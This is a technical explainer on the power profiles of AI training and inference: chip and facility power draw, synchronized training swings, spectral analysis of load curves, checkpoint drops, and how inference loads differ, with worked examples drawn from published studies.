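# Power Profiles of AI Training and Inference: Swings, Smoothing and Identification from Load Curves

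## How AI computing draws electricity and how a load curve is read

The power profile of an AI workload is a record of how much electricity its hardware draws over time. AI data centers mostly do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters, often on thousands of chips. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. The chips in a large training job work in sync, so the job's total draw can rise and fall about once a second, by tens of megawatts in the largest cases. During inference, power draw follows the arrival of requests. Engineers study these profiles to size electrical equipment and to keep the swings from disturbing the grid. More recently, researchers have begun studying whether an outsider could tell what a facility is computing from its power profile alone.

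### From the chip to the grid connection

Most computation in an AI server runs on accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). A chip's power depends on its activity because its circuits use energy each time they switch or move data. Even without work, a chip draws some power, called idle power, to hold the contents of its memory and keep its clocks running. Its thermal design power (TDP) is the manufacturer's rating for sustained power draw, about the level the chip reaches under full load.

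In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of NVIDIA's H100, a GPU with a TDP of 700 W, at 72.5 W when idle and a mean peak of 696 W in a stress test. NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPU is rated at 2.3 kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*.

Both ends of the range are less firm than those figures suggest. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, notes that data center GPUs can exceed their TDP for about 50 milliseconds while their average power over a full second stays within it. At the low end, power depends largely on whether a program is still loaded. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) tracked 756 GPUs in a university cluster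 for 31 days. On one NVIDIA L40S, power stayed near 110 W through ten-second pauses in which the job did almost no work, and fell to about 35 W only when the program ended.

This may explain why published idle figures disagree. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI chips from several makers, puts the H100's idle draw at 20% of TDP, about twice the share that Vercellino and colleagues measured. In its test, each chip settled between the stages of a run, presumably with the model still in memory. Idle draw measured during a job is usually the relevant figure for reading a load curve, since a chip in the middle of a training job does not unload its program.

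Besides its accelerators, a server has ordinary processors (CPUs) that coordinate the work, along with memory, network cards and fans. GPUs account for about 60% of a multi-GPU server's power, according to a figure cited by Lei and colleagues. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) covers servers that each have eight H100 GPUs and a power rating of 10.2 kW. Such a server drew 1.8 kW when idle and 8.4 kW with its GPUs and CPUs under maximum stress. No training workload in the data averaged more than 7.79 kW, about 76% of the rating.

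Servers sit in racks, and AI racks now draw extremely high power. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack draws 190 to 230 kW, according to the review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* by Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026). A typical rack in most data centers still draws far less. In *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found that 4 to 5 kW per rack was most common.

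Electricity enters a facility at the point of interconnection, where the site connects to the grid and a meter can record its total draw. It then passes through transformers, switchgear and usually an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which carries the load on stored energy when grid voltage is disturbed, before reaching the racks. Each stage turns some of the power into heat. Mughees and colleagues give losses of 2 to 3% in distribution within the site, 2 to 4% in the UPS, 4 to 6% in the rack's power supply and 8 to 12% in the voltage regulators on the server boards. After the last two losses, only about 83 to 88% of the power entering a rack supply comes out of the regulators. The cooling needed to remove the heat adds to the facility's total draw.

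Engineers summarize the overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = energy used by the whole facility ÷ energy used by its IT equipment

IT equipment includes servers, storage and networking, so losses inside a server's power supplies and regulators count as IT energy and do not show up in the ratio. Donnellan and colleagues report an average PUE of 1.52 across the facilities they surveyed, with recent builds routinely at 1.3 or lower. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives larger sites proportionally more weight and reports a lower average of 1.36.

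These figures allow a rough estimate. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-GPU servers. At 7.79 kW each, the servers draw 9.7 MW, and at a PUE of 1.3 the facility draws about 12.7 MW. Using the servers' rated power instead would give 16.6 MW, nearly a third too high. Both results are averages. PUE is a poor guide to fast changes in power because it compares energy over a long period, commonly a year, and cooling equipment does not follow second-by-second changes in computation.

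### One training iteration

Training consists of a long series of iterations, each of which runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the model slightly.

1. In the forward pass, each GPU runs its own share of the batch through the model and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions fall from the correct answers.
2. In the backward pass, each GPU works back through the model and computes gradients. For every parameter, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which a small change would alter the loss.
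3. An operation called all-reduce combines the gradients from all the GPUs, usually by averaging them. If four GPUs hold the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the same parameter, each of them ends up with 5.
4. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, updates the model. Every copy of the model receives the same update, so the copies stay identical.

CPUs normally fetch and prepare the next batch while the GPUs work on the current one. When storage or preparation is too slow, the GPUs run out of data and go idle, as *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026) points out.

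The forward and backward passes use the GPU's arithmetic units heavily and bring its power close to TDP. During all-reduce those units do little work and power drops, to near idle according to Choukse and colleagues. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) adds that it stays above true idle, which fits the measurements of loaded but inactive chips. No GPU can begin the next iteration until all of them have finished the exchange, so all the job's GPUs move between high and low power together. Programmers can shorten the low phase by overlapping part of the communication with computation, but most jobs keep a substantial synchronization step at the end of each iteration.

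The job's cadence is the number of iterations it runs per second, in hertz (Hz). It depends on the model, the batch size, the network and the hardware. Choukse and colleagues give a range of about one power drop per second to one every tens of seconds.

A training job also periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's state. When thousands of chips run for weeks, some hardware will fail, and without a checkpoint the operator would have to restart training from the beginning. GPUs may stop computing while the job writes the checkpoint to storage, so power can dip for longer than it does at the end of each iteration, though less often.

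### One inference request

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It answers a request in two stages. In prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results, called the key-value cache, for later use. In decode, the GPU generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

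*The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that prefill draws high power because it keeps the arithmetic units busy, but it ends quickly. During decode, the GPU spends most of its time loading the model's parameters and the cache from memory, which takes less power but continues over many steps. On a power trace, a single long answer would look like a short peak followed by a lower plateau.

How much less power decode draws than prefill depends on the chip. *The xPU-athalon* ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on accelerators from several companies and found that prefill drew 75 to 100% of TDP on all of them. Decode drew roughly 50 to 60% on NVIDIA's A100 and H100, about 80% on AMD's MI300 and as much as prefill on the Cerebras CS-3. A clear step between the two stages is therefore partly a feature of NVIDIA hardware. A serving system also handles many requests at once, each at a different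 point in its answer, so their peaks blur together.

### The load curve and its timescales

A load curve is a graph of power against time. It can describe a single chip or an entire site, and it looks very different at different timescales.

Over milliseconds, the power of a single GPU briefly exceeds its TDP. Over seconds, a training job's power alternates between high and low as the job iterates. Over minutes, the curve shows jobs starting, stopping, failing and writing checkpoints. When Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a language model (trained an existing model further) on 2 to 16 servers, power took about three minutes to build up while the software loaded the model and its data. Over days and weeks, inference power rises and falls with users' habits. A large training run can last for months, and Mughees and colleagues observe that at hourly resolution it resembles a steady industrial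 load. Faster measurements of the same job can show large power swings.

A power swing is a repeated rise and fall in power, measured from peak to trough. A ramp is a one-way change, such as when a job starts or stops, measured in megawatts per second or per minute. Utilities may limit both, because even a slow ramp can require power plants to change their output by a large amount, and a modest swing can do harm because it repeats.

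A hypothetical training job, called the example job from here on, draws 100 MW while its chips compute and 70 MW while they communicate. It completes one iteration per second and spends 65% of each iteration computing. Its power swing is 30 MW, and its average draw is 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 70 = 89.5 MW. If the operator raised its draw steadily from zero to 100 MW over five minutes, the ramp rate would be 20 MW per minute.

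### How a regular cycle becomes a spectral line

A swing that is plain in a clean record can be hard to see when other loads fluctuate too, but it can still be detected because it repeats regularly. Suppose someone records five minutes of the example job, cuts the curve into 300 one-second strips and averages them. The drop from 100 to 70 MW falls at the same place in every strip, so the average keeps it, while unrelated fluctuations mostly cancel. With 0.9-second strips, the drop would fall a tenth of a second later in each successive strip, and the average would be nearly flat.

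The Fourier transform makes a similar comparison for many frequencies at once. It expresses the record as a sum of smooth waves and computes the strength of each. A plot of strength against frequency is called the frequency spectrum. The example job produces a narrow peak, or spectral line, at 1 Hz. It also produces weaker lines at 2 Hz, 3 Hz and higher multiples, because a single smooth wave cannot reproduce the cycle's sharp edges. A longer record can distinguish frequencies that are closer together, and a five-minute record can distinguish those about 0.003 Hz apart.

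Real jobs do not repeat at perfectly regular intervals, so the spectral line has some width and can drift. In a production training job that Choukse and colleagues recorded, the energy of the fluctuations lay mainly between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Inference has no comparable rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated both kinds of load and deliberately made the inference noisy. It fluctuated more than training in the frequency range they searched, but its spectrum had about a tenth of the contrast between peak and background. Anyone judging by the size of the fluctuations alone would therefore have mistaken inference for training. Because the traces were simulated, the tenfold gap is more an illustration of the principle than a figure to expect at a real meter.

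### Who reads load curves

Operators read load curves because they pay for both the energy and the equipment that delivers it. Lei and colleagues found that loaded but inactive GPUs accounted for 10.7% of the energy their jobs used, which a count of GPU-hours would not show. Peaks also determine how many servers can share a power feed. Vercellino and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which training left only about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, compared with 21% for inference, so an operator has much more room to add servers to an inference cluster. Utilities also compare planned with actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, and they may charge penalties or order a reduction when the two differ by too much.

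Grid engineers have to keep generation matched to demand at every moment. Older cloud data centers made this fairly easy. They ran millions of small jobs with staggered starts, and their total draw changed over minutes or hours, according to *EasyRider* (2026). Single sites are now often planned at 500 MW to 1.5 GW and can ramp within seconds, according to the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of power system specialists. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's main transmission grid, issued an alert on such loads in May 2026. In *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC asks grid planners to collect each facility's purpose (training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or conventional computing), its fastest expected ramp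 in megawatts per minute, and the split between IT equipment and other loads such as cooling.

Others want to use load curves to verify what a facility computes. Governments or companies might one day agree to limit or report large training runs, and someone would then have to check compliance. Kimpson and colleagues point out that on-chip activity logs, network traffic monitoring and staff interviews all require some trust in the operator's hardware or personnel. An inspector could instead clamp a tamper-protected power meter around a facility's input cable. Such a meter can show that a load is periodic but not that training causes it, so any other machinery with a cycle of about a second could set off the same detector.

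## Why synchronized training makes power swing, and how to estimate the swing

The size of a training job's power swing depends mostly on whether its chips' power use rises and falls together. If it does, the swing is proportional to the number of chips, but if the chips follow the same cycle at unrelated times, there is almost no swing.

### How the fluctuations of many chips combine

Suppose the example job runs on 100,000 chips. Each chip and its share of the facility's other equipment draw 1,000 W while the chip computes and 700 W while it communicates. When all the chips switch from computing to communicating at the same time, the load falls by 100,000 × 300 W, or 30 MW.

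If the same chips run the same cycle with unrelated timing, about 65,000 of them compute and 35,000 communicate at any moment, so the total stays close to its 89.5 MW average. It still varies slightly because the number of chips computing varies by chance. One chip's draw has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 300 × √(0.65 × 0.35), or 143 W. For independent chips, the squares of their standard deviations add, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of chips, reaching about 45 kW (143 W × √100,000). When the chips run in lockstep, the standard deviations themselves add, giving 14.3 MW, or 316 times as much.

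Power companies have always relied on this kind of cancellation, which *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) calls load diversity. The paper distinguishes correlated demand from synchronized demand. On a hot day, all the air conditioners in a city work harder, so their demand is correlated, but their compressors switch on and off at different moments, so they are not synchronized. On residential lines, the sum of the customers' individual peaks is typically 1.4 to 3 times the line's actual peak.

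The all-reduce at the end of every iteration realigns the chips in a training job, so their power drops coincide. If the chips never waited for each other, two that differed in speed by 1% would drift a full cycle apart after 100 iterations.

A Google chart gives a rough idea of the difference in practice. In *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) read the chart as showing power fluctuations of about 1.5 MW in a cloud data center and 15 MW in an AI data center.

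Separate training jobs share no all-reduce, so their swings should partly cancel. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (Le Roux Tardif, 2026) examines whether a shared power cap could synchronize them anyway. Operators often install more servers than their power feed could supply at full draw, and slow the chips down when total power approaches a cap. Each job's speed then depends on how much power the others draw. In the paper's model, a cap that acts quickly spreads the jobs' peaks apart, while one that acts with a delay of more than half an iteration (over one second for a two-second iteration) can align them. Nearly identical jobs can also settle into evenly spaced groups, which moves the combined swing to a multiple of the iteration frequency. These results come from analysis and simulation, with no data from a real facility, so it is still sensible to start by assuming that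 the combined swing of unrelated jobs grows with the square root of their number.

### From a chip count to megawatts

A simple formula turns a chip count into a load:

P(t) = N[P_idle + (P_peak − P_idle)ρ(t)]

N is the number of chips working in lockstep, P_idle and P_peak are the power one chip draws at rest and at full load, and ρ(t) is the chips' activity at time t, from 0 to 1. The formula assumes that power rises linearly with activity. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) makes the same assumption and cites measurements of modern accelerators that roughly support it.

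With an idle draw of 200 W per chip, the example job has a ρ of 1 and a load of 100 MW during computation. During communication each chip draws 700 W, so ρ is (700 − 200) ÷ (1,000 − 200), or 0.625. If the chips fell to idle instead, the load would drop to 20 MW, a swing of 80 MW. For the same hardware, the estimated swing therefore depends on how active the chips remain while they communicate, which a data sheet does not give.

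*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* considers the worst case, in which H100s alternate between 700 W and about 100 W. The facility has to draw more power than the chips receive, so the paper divides the 600 W difference by 0.9, the assumed efficiency of the equipment between the grid and the chip. This gives a swing of 667 W per H100. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore swings by 66.7 MW, between 11.1 and 77.8 MW.

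According to the study, cooling power varies at frequencies below 0.1 Hz, so this calculation leaves it out. Multiplying the swing by PUE would wrongly add cooling back in.

Measured power swings are smaller than the worst case, a drop from full rated power to idle. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) cites measurements by Elsayed and colleagues, who recorded the power of eight-GPU H100 servers 50 times a second during fine-tuning of a small Llama model. The servers drew about 82.5% of rated power most of the time and about 24.9% for 12% of the time, a swing of 58% of the rating. On the servers that Newkirk and colleagues measured, a drop from full rating to idle would be 82% of the rating, so using that figure would overestimate the swing by about 40%. Background communication during the low phase seems to account for at least part of the difference.

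### What developers have documented

Meta gave an early public account of these swings in July 2024, after training a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that tens of thousands of GPUs could raise or lower their power at the same time, changing the data center's draw by on the order of tens of megawatts. This could happen when GPUs waited for a checkpoint or for communication to finish, or when the whole job started or shut down. Meta expected the problem to continue with larger models.

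The passage does not give a figure for each cause, but the size of the cluster limits how large the swings could be. The job's 16,384 GPUs would fill 2,048 eight-GPU servers. Newkirk and colleagues measured 8.4 kW per server at maximum stress and 1.8 kW at idle, so a complete stop would cut power by about 13.5 MW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the IT capacity of Meta's full 24,000-GPU cluster at 30 MW. A change of tens of megawatts would therefore require nearly everything in the building to stop or start together, and the dips at the end of ordinary iterations were probably smaller.

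The published settings also give an estimate of how often iterations repeat. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For most of the run, each batch held about 16.8 million tokens, so each iteration took about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. Meta reports 430 trillion operations a second per GPU on 8,192 GPUs and 400 trillion on 16,384. At those speeds, an iteration would have taken about 11.6 seconds (0.09 Hz) on 8,192 GPUs and 6.2 seconds (0.16 Hz) on 16,384. Both rates are much slower than the 1 Hz that grid studies often assume.

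In August 2025, Choukse and colleagues published a power waveform measured during a large production job on racks of H100 servers. The power fluctuated mainly at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The researchers expect the swing to grow in proportion to both the number of GPUs and each GPU's peak power.

The waveform is more complicated than two alternating levels. *EasyRider* uses a test signal built from it and reports that the deepest dips come about every 22 seconds, which produces a strong spectral peak near 0.045 Hz, well below the main band. The trace evidently contains shallow dips every few seconds or less and deeper ones at longer intervals, and it is not obvious which kind marks the end of an iteration.

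A smaller recording may help explain the extra dips. Newkirk and colleagues show eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with power close to a square wave. They report that power drops across the whole system when the machines check partial results against each other, pass on parameter updates, write new weights to memory, or load more training data.

Grid instruments outside data centers have recorded a similar oscillation. A year of synchrophasor records from Dominion, the utility that serves much of Virginia's data center industry, contained one at about 0.40 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), it first looked like a grid stability problem.

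Developers were improvising remedies by this time. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a setting in PyTorch, a widely used training framework, that made GPUs run dummy calculations to keep their power draw up. Engineers named it "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup". The analysts estimate that the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year at a gigawatt site. xAI instead chose Tesla's Megapack batteries for its Colossus cluster in Memphis.

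### Ko and Zhu's load model

A square wave with fixed levels and timing is too regular for many purposes. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, add random variation. Every job has a base cadence f₀, and iteration i lasts

T_i = 1 ÷ [f₀(1 + ξ_i)]

where ξ_i is a small random number. The job spends a share r_i of that time at high power and the rest at low power:

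P_high = P̂(1 + a_i + η(t))

P_low = P̂(1 − b_i + η′(t))

P̂ is the job's nominal computing power. The term a_i shifts the high level slightly between iterations, b_i is the depth of the drop, and the two η terms add fast noise within each phase. Ko and Zhu use different values for training from scratch and for fine-tuning.

| Quantity | Training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Base cadence | 0.5–1.5 Hz | 0.3–0.7 Hz |
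| Variation in cadence between iterations | 10% | 10% |
| Share of each cycle at high power | 55–80% | 70–90% |
| Average drop from high to low | 30% | 80% |
| Variation in each level between iterations | 5% | 3% |
| Noise within the high phase | 2–5% | 1–3% |
| Noise within the low phase | 1–3% | 0.5–2% |

*Variation and noise are standard deviations. Those for power levels are shares of nominal power.*

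The example job follows this model without the randomness. With randomness, one iteration might have ξ = 0.1, r = 0.7 and a 33% drop in power. It would last 0.91 seconds, drawing about 100 MW for the first 0.64 seconds and about 67 MW for the rest.

Ko and Zhu had no access to measurements from a full facility, but they found that their curves looked like published traces, and researchers at Amazon's cloud division and Meta told them the behavior matched their experience. Some of their values have little evidence behind them. The cadence range comes from reports that linked data centers to grid oscillations near 1 Hz, but by the estimate above, Meta's run was several times slower.

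The 10% variation in cadence looks too high. Ko and Zhu took it from the variability of GPU utilization, which differs from the variability of iteration times. Each iteration starts when the last one ends, so timing errors accumulate. With 10% variation at a cadence of 1 Hz, they would reach one second, a full cycle, after about 100 iterations. A rough calculation gives a spectral line about 0.06 Hz wide, some twenty times the frequency resolution of a five-minute record. Le Roux Tardif describes the iterations of a run as nearly identical, which would make the real line much narrower. Loads simulated with 10% variation may therefore be too hard a test for a detector.

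Ko and Zhu model a whole facility as the sum of independent jobs. They assign 90% of the AI load to one large training job, 5% to smaller training jobs and 5% to fine-tuning, a split they call an educated estimate. With 100 MW of AI load, the main job would swing by 27 MW. The others could add at most 5.5 MW, even if all their swings coincided, so cancellation between jobs hardly matters when one job dominates to this extent.

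### The component at the cadence

Equipment on the grid can respond strongly at some frequencies and weakly at others, so engineers also need to know how much of a swing falls at each frequency. For a square-wave load, Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, give a formula that works out to

A_h = (2ΔP ÷ hπ) × |sin(hπD)|

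ΔP is the peak-to-trough swing, and D is the share of the cycle spent at high power. A_h is the amplitude, measured from middle to peak, of the wave at h times the cadence.

For h = 1 the formula follows from a short calculation. To find the 1 Hz component of the example job, multiply the load curve by a 1 Hz wave, average over one cycle and double the result. The constant 70 MW drops out, because the wave is positive for as long as it is negative. What remains is the extra 30 MW during the computing phase. If the wave peaks in the middle of that phase, the result is

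2 × 30 × ∫ cos(2πu) du, from u = −D/2 to D/2, = (2 × 30 ÷ π) × sin(πD)

With D = 0.65 this gives 19.1 × 0.891, or about 17 MW.

The 1 Hz wave thus covers 34 MW from peak to trough, more than the 30 MW swing it comes from. It can be larger because the waves at higher frequencies cut off its peaks and fill in its troughs, so that the sum of all the waves is a flat-topped curve between 70 and 100 MW. In the example job, the higher-frequency waves have amplitudes of 7.7 MW at 2 Hz, 1.0 MW at 3 Hz and 4.5 MW at 4 Hz.

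The amplitude depends on D as well as on the size of the swing. With the same 30 MW swing, a job that computes for half of each cycle has a 1 Hz amplitude of 19.1 MW, the highest possible. The amplitude falls to 11.2 MW if the job computes for 80% of the cycle, and to 3 MW at 95%. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* points out that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, can spend more than half of an iteration communicating. Dense models usually compute for well over half of it. A mixture-of-experts job can therefore have a larger amplitude than a dense job with the same swing.

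The study treats the square wave as an upper limit, since real jobs draw more power at their low points, have less regular timing and change power levels more gradually. Le Roux Tardif shows that the limit holds only for the component at the cadence. If an iteration contains several bursts of computing, the components at two or three times the cadence can exceed the square-wave figures.

The 1 Hz component of the swing barely changes if power ramps between levels instead of jumping. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but server power supplies hold their input current for one or two cycles of the grid's alternating current, so a facility's load takes roughly 50 milliseconds to change, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* Replacing an instantaneous jump with a straight 50-millisecond ramp lowers the 1 Hz component by less than 1% and a 10 Hz component by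 about a third.

### Checkpoints, failures, starts and stops

Some changes in a job's power are larger than the dip at the end of an iteration but much rarer. They need a separate estimate because they may set the facility's largest ramp, even though they add almost nothing to the spectral line at the iteration frequency.

Checkpoints are the most regular of these events. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) includes a power record from the training of OLMo 2 7B, an openly documented language model. Average power stayed above 600 W per H100 during training and fell to just over 100 W during each checkpoint. A single run can produce thousands of these drops. The curve looks steady between checkpoints, probably because it has only one point per logging step, which is too few to show changes within an iteration.

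The fall is fast. In a test with GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) recorded a GPU board's current dropping from near its peak to almost nothing within milliseconds. Sources disagree more about how long the drop lasts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give a few milliseconds as typical, which seems short for a large model. Meta's GPUs each had to save up to 4 GB. Moving 4 GB at 50 GB per second, roughly the speed of the link between a GPU and its server's main memory, takes 80 milliseconds, even before anything reaches storage.

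The interval varies too. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) followed a training job on 504 GPUs and found utilization above 99%, with brief dips about every 2 hours and 13 minutes during stable training. The interval between checkpoints changed with the training configuration. (The high utilization does not mean that power was constant. The usual measure counts the time in which a GPU runs any program at all, including a communication program.)

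*Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) models a checkpoint with one number, the share of power κ that the job retains:

checkpoint drop = (1 − κ) × power before the checkpoint

If the example job fell to its 20 MW idle level, κ would be 0.2 and power would drop by 80 MW, then recover equally steeply. Much smaller drops can cause trouble where there is no large grid to absorb them. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (Ma, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a data center on an isolated power system, where drops of 1 to 3 MW were enough to disturb the frequency.

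Failures are less predictable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unplanned, or about one unplanned interruption every three hours. GPU problems caused 58.7% of the unplanned ones. A fault in a single 700 W GPU could force the entire job to restart, which could cut the load by more than 10 MW until the job resumed. At the same failure rate per GPU, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour.

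Power can jump at the start of a job, when thousands of chips begin work together. Bashir and colleagues give ramps of tens to hundreds of megawatts per second for starts, checkpoints, fault recoveries and synchronization points. When a run ends, unlike in the other events, the load may not come back. If the operator has no other work ready, the example job's power falls from 100 MW to 20 MW and stays there, or falls further once the programs unload.

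### What changes the depth and the cadence

Programmers overlap communication with computation mainly to save time, but this also changes the power curve. If GPUs do useful work during the exchange, the low level rises. Raising it from 70 to 85 MW in the example job would halve both the swing and its 1 Hz component. Overlap can instead shorten the low phase without raising its power. If the job still computes for 0.65 seconds but communicates for only 10% of the cycle, each iteration takes 0.72 seconds and the cadence rises to about 1.4 Hz. The peaks and troughs don't show this improvement, because the swing is still 30 MW, but its component at the new cadence is only 5.9 MW.

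The swing grows with the number of GPUs, while the cadence depends on how the developers set the batch size. Meta kept the batch size fixed when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, which nearly halved the estimated iteration time. Each GPU also did less computing between exchanges, and its average speed fell by 7%. If communication takes up a growing share of the cycle in this way, D moves toward one half, which strengthens the line at the cadence beyond the increase from the extra GPUs.

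Developers can also enlarge the batch along with the cluster, or use gradient accumulation, in which each GPU processes several small batches before the exchange. Both methods lengthen each iteration, so the power swings come less often. Meta doubled its batch size twice during the run. On the same hardware at the same speed, its first batches of 4 million tokens would have taken about 1.6 seconds each, compared with 6.2 seconds for the later, larger ones. The frequency of a line in the power spectrum can therefore change by a factor of about four even when the model stays the same.

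Meta saw its training speed vary by 1 to 2% with the time of day because midday heat affected the GPUs' clock speeds. If a job's power swings at 1 Hz, that variation shifts the frequency by 0.01 to 0.02 Hz, several times the frequency resolution of a five-minute record.

In clusters with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, network problems can prolong an all-reduce and leave GPUs idle for a few seconds, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Bashir and colleagues describe faster oscillations caused by slow machines and by pipeline bubbles, the gaps in which a GPU that holds some of the model's layers waits for the GPUs that hold the others. Krajacic and colleagues mention fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz within the computing phase.

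Less synchronous training would reduce the swing at its source. Choukse and colleagues call for more work on it, though they note that asynchronous methods, in which GPUs apply updates without waiting for the others, have had problems with accuracy and convergence. If the example job consisted of ten equal groups with unrelated timing, its typical 1 Hz amplitude would fall from 17 MW to about 5.4 MW (17 ÷ √10). If the chips exchanged results only every tenth iteration but still all stopped together to do it, the swing would have a lower frequency but the same depth.

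### Why reported drops range from 30% to near idle

Published figures for the drop range from 30% to 95% and can seem contradictory. Ko and Zhu use an average of 30%. Krajacic and colleagues show a profile that falls by half and cite reports of loads that fall by 90%. *EasyRider* gives 80% for an H100 and 80 to 95% for large clusters.

Much of the spread comes from where power is measured. Suppose every GPU in a facility reduces its power by 80% and everything else stays constant. GPUs account for about 60% of a server's power, so the server's draw falls by 48%. At a PUE of 1.3, the facility's draw at the meter falls by 37%. Some facility-scale figures are chip figures multiplied by the number of GPUs. *EasyRider* gives an example of 50,000 GPUs that drop from 35 MW to 7 MW. The 35 MW peak is 700 W per GPU, exactly the H100's TDP, which leaves nothing for CPUs, power losses or cooling.

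The size of the power drop also depends on the type of event. A GPU may be idle during a checkpoint, but during an all-reduce it still has to move and add up gradients. The drop of more than 80% in the OLMo record occurred during checkpoints, so applying that percentage to every iteration would overstate the regular swing.

Hardware and settings account for part of the rest, but their effect follows no simple rule. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) trained the same weather-forecasting model on two generations of NVIDIA GPU. Power regularly fell to a baseline on the older A100s but not on the H100s, and a smaller batch per GPU narrowed the power range further. In the language-model measurements by Elsayed and colleagues, however, H100 power did fall, to a low level 70% below the high one.

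Without a measurement of the job, an engineer can only estimate a range. The example job's power could swing by anywhere from 30 MW, if the chips stay fairly active while they communicate, to 80 MW, if they go idle. The amplitude at 1 Hz would be between 17 and 45 MW.

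## What inference, cryptocurrency mining and cloud computing look like

A large training job's power swings regularly because its chips repeatedly wait for one another. Inference servers, mining machines and ordinary cloud servers don't synchronize like this, and their load curves depend instead on when requests arrive, what electricity costs and how many unrelated tasks share a site.

### Inference from second to second

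The two stages of inference are easiest to see when a chip handles one request, or one fixed group of requests, at a time. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power draw of an AMD MI300X accelerator running the small language model Llama-3.1-8B. Prefill took about one second and decode a little over two, with brief spikes above the chip's TDP throughout. *AIMeter* (2025) separated the stages with a 15-second pause and measured a prefill peak nearly 90 W above decode on an NVIDIA A800. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) gives typical levels of 80 to 90% of TDP for prefill and 40 to 60% for decode, which on an H100 would be 560 to 630 W and 280 to 420 W.

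Prefill time grows with the length of the prompt, and decode time is roughly the number of tokens in the answer times the time per token. A request to summarize a long document therefore produces a longer prefill peak and a shorter decode plateau than a short question with a long answer.

How a server groups its requests matters more. With static batching, it collects a group of requests, runs prefill on all of them, and then decodes them together. *AGFT* (2025) measured roughly 280 to 325 W during prefill and a stable level of about 300 W during decode, so in that test the two stages drew similar power, but decode was steadier. With continuous batching, now the usual method for online services, the server admits a new request as soon as it has room and returns each answer when it is complete, so some requests are in prefill while others are in decode. *AGFT* recorded high, constantly fluctuating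 power with this method and no visible boundary between the stages.

Under continuous batching, power mostly follows the number of requests in progress. Wilkins and colleagues sent an H100 one request every four seconds on average. Power jumped when a request arrived, stayed level during decode and dropped when an answer was finished. If each request takes eight seconds, an average of two are in progress. When requests arrive at random, the number in progress typically varies by about the square root of its average. That variation is 71% of the average when the average is two requests, and 12% when it is 64. A busy server's power is therefore steadier, and it has no regular cycle because requests arrive at random.

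### Inference over minutes and days

Vercellino and colleagues ran Llama-3 70B, a larger language model, on a server with four H100s and sampled its power ten times a second. They kept the request rate constant for three minutes at a time. Average power rose with the rate until it leveled off near 2.8 kW at about 25 prompts per second. The curve also had sudden drops. Coding requests and ordinary conversation produced similar curves.

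That plateau is 80% of the 3.52 kW combined rating of the server's GPUs and CPUs. Each GPU drew between 530 and 670 W, depending on how hard the CPUs were working, which is well above the usual range for decode alone. The training workloads that Newkirk and colleagues studied averaged at most 76% of their servers' rating, although that rating also covers fans and other parts. A busy inference server can draw about as much power as a training server, so a high average draw is poor evidence of training.

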